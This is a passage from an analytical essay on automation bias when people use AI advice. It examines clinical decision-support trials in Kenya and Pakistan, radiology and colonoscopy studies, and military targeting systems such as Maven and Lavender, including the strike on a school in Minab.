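As with the care summaries, the gap can't be seen in any single decision. The state could find it by comparing how often all its judges override the recommendation for people of different races with the same score. To do this, it would have to record the recommendation as well as the decision.

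## Diagnostic advice to doctors

Medical researchers can count mistakes directly, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer that other doctors can work out from the notes or the scan. By contrast, nobody learns how a defendant held on cash bail would have behaved if released. Medical researchers can also give people advice that is known to be wrong and see who follows it, a test the Home Office could have run with its withdrawn asylum summaries but did not.

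In Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors when an LLM checked their notes. In Pakistan, physicians did much worse with flawed LLM advice than with sound advice, even though they had been trained to evaluate LLM output. How often the advice was wrong explains much of the difference between these results, although when the doctor sees the advice probably also matters.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness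 and colleagues, 2025) describes this newer version.

The new AI Consult runs while the clinician fills in five important fields of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. When she finishes one and moves on, the software sends everything she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that summarise clinical guidelines and describe Penda's setting. In about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

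- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that she can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and a pop-up appears that she must acknowledge before she can continue. She may then leave her decision as it was.

Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. It first ran the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda also had to adjust what counts as a red alert, because clinicians start to ignore alerts when there are too many. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, but became more lenient about gaps in the medical history. It added the green tick late in the process, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert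 was coming.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, though their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

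The table gives the results from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the system. The last two columns are approximate and are calculated from the other figures.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
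| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 50% |

Even when doctors had the tool, the panel found a treatment error in about half of the visits. Some of these may not have been real errors, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained one only moderately more often than expected by chance. Such disagreement tends to hide differences between groups rather than create them, so it is no reason to doubt that the records improved.

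It is less clear how much care improved. The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompts them to write more. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but began recording the answer only after an alert, the panel would see one fewer error even though the patient got the same care. Fuller notes may explain part of the large fall in history-taking errors. They are a less plausible explanation for the panel's finding that clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medicine less often.

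Patients did not report a clear benefit. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. Chance could easily explain that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients may also be poor judges of the care they received. Those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those whose medicines were all appropriate (7.9% compared with 12.3%), probably because they had received the medicines they came for.

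Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and two concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The software ran silently for clinicians in this group so that Penda could compare the groups, and it logged several red alerts that nobody saw. The other patient was an infant with a low oxygen level, whose clinician did have the tool. AI Consult recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the red alerts, which did not appear reliably in the first weeks. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three reports the tool had missed a problem, in one case a prescription that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

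### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

For the first month, AI Consult had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. Penda tracked what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of some part of the record was still red. This rate started at 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the red alerts were not resolving many more of the problems than clinicians who could not. Some alerts came too late to be useful, because the number of requests had slowed the software or because the clinician wrote her notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

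Penda made the software faster and started a campaign. A well-performing colleague at each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders reviewed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Penda told each clinician her left-in-red rate and her rank among her peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been chance, to 12.7%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the campaign, because the faster software arrived at about the same time.

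The extra attention made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks.

Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate is risky because it rewards agreement with the tool whether or not the tool is right. Among visits whose last check on the diagnosis was red, the physician panel found a diagnostic error in 46%. In the rest, the panel saw nothing seriously wrong with a diagnosis that the tool had flagged as a safety problem. The treatment alerts were better, since the panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose last check on treatment was red. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool had brought their rate down to zero. They may have been practising better medicine, or they may have stopped questioning the alerts. The overall results favour the first explanation,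 since no type of error became more common in the group with the tool, but the rate alone doesn't show which is true.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and chose the physicians on the panel. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The panel didn't know who had the tool, which protects well against biased ratings but not against a favourable choice of what to measure and emphasise. The trial that followed is therefore important.

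### The trial of patients' outcomes

Four days after the first study ended, a team led from the Kenya Medical Research Institute's programme with Wellcome began to test almost the same tool in all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the research. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

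The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level or coming to harm. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other.

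Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

As in the first study, the records were better with the tool. Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of their rating the diagnosis or the treatment plan more appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. The title of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, refers to this result and is true of decisions as the physicians read them in the records. The groups did not differ detectably on the particular decisions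 that the trial tracked, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly and whether clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

Individual patients may still have gained a lot. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says she would have sent a child home if the tool had not double-checked her work. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such cases can be real but too rare to show up in an average.

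The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. The researchers added no incentives for clinicians to use it, whereas Penda had found that it needed a campaign to get them to do so. Some clinicians in the group without the tool may have had access to it in the first study, until a few days earlier, and kept what they had learned.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases.

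This is the opposite of automation bias. The clinicians were free to override the tool, and most of the advice they rejected was good. The panel may have been too lenient towards the tool, because its members saw the advice when they judged it. The physicians in the first study judged the records without seeing any alerts, and they agreed with the tool less often. But the panel would have to be wrong about a great many alerts for over-reliance to be the main concern at Penda. Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were bad, too few to show how well clinicians reject bad ones.

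### Deliberately wrong advice in Pakistan

To learn that, researchers have to introduce errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources.

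The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the physicians the model's original recommendations and gave the other half a version with errors they had added to three of the six. Three reviewers who did not know each physician's group then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
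|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages appear to cover all six cases. If they do, and the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on each case with flawed advice was about twice the average loss, or 28 points on the reasoning score.

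Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, which surely explains some of it. But the trial had no group that worked without an LLM. A physician who sees that a recommendation is wrong, ignores it and works alone may still score lower than a colleague who received a correct one, because the colleague had help. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the comparison group got from good advice.

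How much of the 14-point gap in Pakistan is harm from bad advice depends on how much good advice helps, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve American physicians' reasoning about written cases. The physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies by Sánchez (2026). If good advice helped as little in Pakistan, nearly all of the gap would be harm. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from an LLM when they have had training in AI, as the physicians in Pakistan had.

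The physicians still missed some errors after taking the course. The trial can't show whether the course made them any better at catching errors, because all of them had taken it.

Advice that is wrong half the time is also far worse than what clinicians at Penda received. If each piece of wrong advice causes a loss of 28 points and 5% of the advice is wrong, the average loss is only 1.4 points, which a small benefit from the other 95% would outweigh. The loss per error might be larger in that case, since people check less when a system is usually right. Still, Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, which doesn't show the overall effect of advice in ordinary use.

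A later trial gave 72 physicians with AI training advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three other LLMs' ratings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true gain could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Unlike AI Consult's light, which warns clinicians about their own work, the light in this trial warned physicians about the AI's advice.

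### Whether experience protects

Experienced doctors should be harder to mislead because they have seen more cases. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this in an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists, grouped as inexperienced, moderately experienced or very experienced. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The images came with ratings supposedly from an AI system, some of which were wrong.

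All three groups did worse when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that in those cases the moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 24.8% of the time. The very experienced radiologists did better but still got most of these cases wrong. They were correct 45.5% of the time, more than 36 points below their usual level.

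Experience helped most when the supposed AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. Inexperienced radiologists followed these ratings significantly more often than the others did. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, the inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that the most experienced group of readers was completely protected from being misled by the AI's false findings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of a blood vessel, on brain scans from the same 20 cases with and without AI. The study reports how often they gave a scan the lowest rating, "unremarkable", when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

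| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Each row probably covers only three people, so one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the result in the last row. The only errors the aneurysm readers faced in this comparison were also false alarms, the kind of error where experience had helped most in mammography. Together, the two studies suggest that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice by an amount that varies with the task. A hospital can't count on senior staff to catch the errors, and it should worry more about junior staff, who are most likely to want the help.

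Doctors can also read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. In a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists rated breast images and separately chose how to manage the patient, with a risk estimate from an LLM on the screen. When the estimate was wrong, some trainees rated the image correctly but then changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. According to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, this happened in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly. This is a good example of what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. A study that scores only the reading of the image will therefore miss some of the harm.

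### Detection without AI after routine use

In all of these experiments, wrong advice caused the harm. Advice that is usually right might also make a doctor perform worse, if she gets out of practice at working without it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

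A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. No group of doctors went without AI over the same months, so some other change in the clinics, such as a heavier workload, could be responsible. The patients may have changed too. Once a clinic has the software, it still does some examinations without it, and those may be of patients in whom there is less to find. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right for a single study of this design.

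Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone who is used to a box appearing around each growth may search the screen less carefully when the software is off, even if she can still recognise an adenoma as well as ever. Careless searching might improve within days of a reminder, while lost skill would need retraining. A trial could separate the two by randomly giving some doctors the software for several months, then turning it off for everyone and recording how quickly any gap between the groups closed.

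The possible loss also has to be weighed against the software's benefit while it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another, of 1,058 patients, from 20.3% to 29.1%. These gains of 9 to 14 points are larger than the 6-point fall without AI, so a clinic whose software always works would probably still find adenomas in more patients than it did before. However, most of the additional adenomas were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer. The patients who would be worse off are those whose doctor has become used to the software and then has to work without it, because it has failed or because she has moved to a clinic that doesn't have it.

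Clinicians at Penda, by contrast, seemed to improve. Among those with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool taught clinicians to avoid problems before it pointed them out. They may be right, but GPT-4o both set the standard and judged the records against it, so clinicians could also have learned to write notes that it rates well. Nobody turned the tool off to see how clinicians managed without it, whereas the colonoscopy study in effect did.

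### What separates help from harm

The accuracy of the system probably explains more than any other factor. Mammography shows this well because a large trial can be compared with the experiment that used wrong suggestions. MASAI, which Sánchez also reviews, randomised almost 106,000 women in Sweden to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. If the AI had caused them to miss more cancers, more would have come to light between screenings, but these cancers were no more common with AI.

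MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible because radiologists can be bad at rejecting wrong suggestions and still do better overall if wrong suggestions are rare enough, as the accuracy formula in the worked example implies. But a hospital needs to know how accurate a system is with its own patients, which can differ greatly from what the developer reports. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model, already in use in hospitals, that scored 0.63 in an independent test on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The form of the input also matters. In a study of chest imaging covered by AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when it used radiologists' written descriptions, and the older GPT-4o was right 27% of the time when it used the images themselves, though both could produce a fluent explanation.

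The effect of having the doctor judge first is harder to assess, because none of these studies varied only the order. Clinicians at Penda write down a diagnosis before AI Consult comments on it, so they can compare the advice with their own view. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists had the suggestion when they gave their rating, and in Pakistan the physicians could consult ChatGPT before forming any opinion. The order may well have contributed to the different results, but so may the quality of the advice, which was wrong in half of the cases in Pakistan. Judging first is clearly not enough, since the trainees who changed a patient's management had already worked out the correct rating.

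It also matters how much of the task the advice completes. When it completes more, the doctor does less herself and has less to check the advice against if it is wrong. A red alert at Penda interrupts the clinician and flags a specific problem, such as a missing vital sign or an antibiotic the patient may not need, so she has to reconsider what she has just done. ChatGPT's recommendations in Pakistan could supply the diagnosis itself, which a hurried physician can adopt without doing any reasoning. In colonoscopy, the software does part of the searching.

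By this standard, the riskiest part of AI Consult is the green tick, because clinicians can easily take it, unlike a red alert, as permission to stop thinking. The physician panel found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits whose last check on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those whose last check on treatment was green. A clinician who reads the tick as approval will miss these mistakes, which would be an error of omission. There was no sign of this during the study, as treatment errors in visits that triggered only a few checks were about equally common with and without the tool. But the study lasted less than three months, and complacency tends to grow with a long run of good results. Now that its clinicians have had longer to get used to green ticks, Penda could check for complacency by having physicians rate a new set of visits that received them.

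## Maven Smart System and military targeting

Mistakes are much harder to count in war than in medicine, because most of the evidence behind targeting decisions is secret and people may discover a mistake only after the missile has landed. The US military now makes many of these decisions with Maven Smart System, a map-based program that gathers intelligence, marks possible targets and lets staff order a strike from the same screen. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, it helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Those forces destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab that day, killing more than 150 people.

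There is strong evidence that outdated intelligence led to the strike on the school. The evidence that AI contributed is weaker and comes mostly from anonymous officials.

### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the software using Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

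Maven starts by combining data. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East. The data can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, which analysts used to consult on separate screens or on paper. Computer-vision models then search the images for objects they were trained to recognise and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts check these detections. A user can select a detected object as a target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one and sends the order.

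| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Joins the feeds on one map | Supply the underlying records and keep them current |
| Detecting objects | Labels possible targets in images | Analysts confirm or reject the labels |
| Reviewing a target | Presents the intelligence about it | Analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers assess it |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the options | A user selects one |
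| Ordering the strike | Passes the order on | A commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon |
| Judging the result | Shows sensor feeds of the site | Staff assess the damage |

People act at every stage, but later reviewers depend on what earlier ones recorded. If five reviewers each independently caught half the wrong targets, only about 3% of those targets would get through. But if all five relied on the same outdated record, the later reviewers would be hardly more likely than the first to object to a wrong target.

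Maven also has LLM features, which CSIS reports have so far run on Anthropic's Claude. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that LLMs can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. A commander may therefore receive a label, a ranking and a written summary that seem to confirm each other, although all come from the same data.

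### Users, staffing and accuracy

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, according to the head of the intelligence agency that then ran part of it. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences. CSIS puts the number of users at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated this figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

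The best-known claim about Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The larger cell operated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had a reputation as the most efficient in US history. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in exercises in 2023 and 2024.

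The comparison measures efficiency, not whether 20 people would catch as many wrong targets as 2,000. Because no one lives in the buildings targeted in an exercise, an exercise is also a poor test of this.

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven measure object recognition. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. The models have probably improved a good deal since then. The figures also cover only tanks, which are visually distinctive. A model that was not trained to tell schools from barracks can mistake a school on former military land for a barracks, so even a perfect score on tanks would be little evidence about the risk of a strike like the one in Minab.

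### Tempo in the war against Iran

CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. The two figures are compatible if the pace fell after the first day. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that relays The Atlantic.

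Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, wrote on X on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. David Deptula, a retired commander who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, similarly told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it.

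Cooper's statement describes a human in the loop. It may be true, and it would also be true of the strike on Minab. Whether the commander had effective control depends on what he could learn about each target and how long he had to learn it, and the statement doesn't address either one.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, while classes were in session. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

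President Trump at one point blamed Iran without giving evidence. Within days, however, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. WBOI says that NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry reached this conclusion. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that in March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom.

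The Pentagon has not published the result of the investigation into the school strike. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, although the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the causes of the strike had still not been made public.

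The main independent finding comes from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The mission found no sign of military activity at the school. It also concluded that US forces had been reckless, not just negligent, because they knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts thought the school was the intended point of impact, and that the White House and the State Department rejected the report.

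If the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, the mistake must have been in choosing it. The best evidence that the intelligence was outdated is public. The site had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

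*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest public account of what happened inside the US military. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say the site still had its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven. Bloomberg had reported earlier that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. If so, someone in the military had the correct information seven years before the strike, but it never reached the people who approved the target.

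The UN mission gave a somewhat different account. According to Reuters' summary, the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. Both accounts could be true, since planners may have had an old record of the building and a newer report that the commander was there. The remedies would differ, because updating the database would not correct a false report of a commander's location. On either account, carefully checking recent images would have given planners a strong reason to stop.

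After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because of a misidentification, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth later cut their staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The officials told Bloomberg that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have led anyone to raise concerns.

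### What officials allege about AI

The military's own records had already wrongly listed the school as a base, and nobody in the Los Angeles Times account attributes that error to AI. The officials say only that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

If the officials are right, staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which would be an error of omission. The green tick at Penda carries a similar danger, though the software there did check the clinicians' work. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, and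 added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contracts provide.

Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven checked for inconsistencies poorly, or not at all, before the strike. The new features should help, but they also give staff more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike. Centcom therefore needs to know how often the features miss a problem.

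Another report suggests a problem other than automation bias. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) says CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, and its summary does not establish that any of these warnings concerned the school. If one did, commanders bypassed it, and better alerts alone would not have saved the children.

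The strongest reason for caution about AI's role in the mistake at Minab is that the same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners used maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. An outdated record and a failure to check it are enough to explain the mistake at Minab too.

AI may still have made the failure more likely by speeding up the work. The officials say that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and that in preparing for the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. But the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault also shortened the time for finalising targets. People decided to prepare so many targets so quickly, which software made feasible. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing what each reviewer saw about the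 school and how long they spent on it, if it kept those records.

### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli AI systems used in Gaza allegedly picked wrong targets themselves. The Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Most of what the public knows about them comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed Israeli officers.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published accounts of Lavender from six intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to militant groups. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The magazine had reported in November 2023 that a person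 also reviewed the Gospel's targets before each attack but did not need to spend long on them.

If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking that a target is male might catch a phone a militant passed to his wife, but it catches none of the men Lavender wrongly marked, so *c* in the worked example would be zero for them. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. However, the list is not a count of people Israel attacked, and the 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work.

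The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The dispute is partly over words, because a database that ranks people by likely membership is a decision support system whatever the military calls it. The more important dispute is over whether analysts made the independent assessments that the procedures required, because the military responded to officers' accounts of what they did by describing its procedures.

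Later reporting gave more weight to commanders' orders. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, on the first day of the war, the military authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on a target that would previously have had low priority. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk up to five lives and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its forces acted within the law.

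Under these rules, a strike on a correctly identified junior fighter at home could kill 20 people, and more accurate software would not have prevented those deaths. Even Lavender's errors depended partly on commanders, since officers told *+972* that the number of names changed with the army's threshold for calling someone a militant.

The software still matters, because permissive rules do more harm when an army has more targets to apply them to. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-based targeting unit had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

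### Whether speed leaves more time for judgement

Supporters of Maven argue that it takes over tedious work and leaves people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. A staff that can process more images could notice the playground as well as the missile launcher. CSIS goes further and claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no measurement of rigour.

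Critics expect commanders to spend the time saved on more targets. Küsters and Conradie argue in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that military AI nominally meets the requirement for a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine human oversight.

Both sides could be right, based on Cukor's own figures. If gathering data took 97% of the work and software eliminated all of it, a commander could cut the staff to about 3% of its size without reducing the time for analysis. Going from 2,000 people to 20 cuts it to 1%, which would leave about a third of the previous analysis time for the same number of targets, unless AI does part of the analysis too. This is only a rough illustration, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the 2003 cell, but it shows that a very large saving in work can still leave people with less time to think.

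Volume matters even if the quality of review stays the same. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 2% of proposed targets are wrong.

| Proposed targets per day | Wrong targets | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Reviewers would have to catch 98% of wrong targets, instead of 80%, to keep the daily number of wrong strikes from rising. If they rushed and caught only 50%, that number would rise 25-fold.

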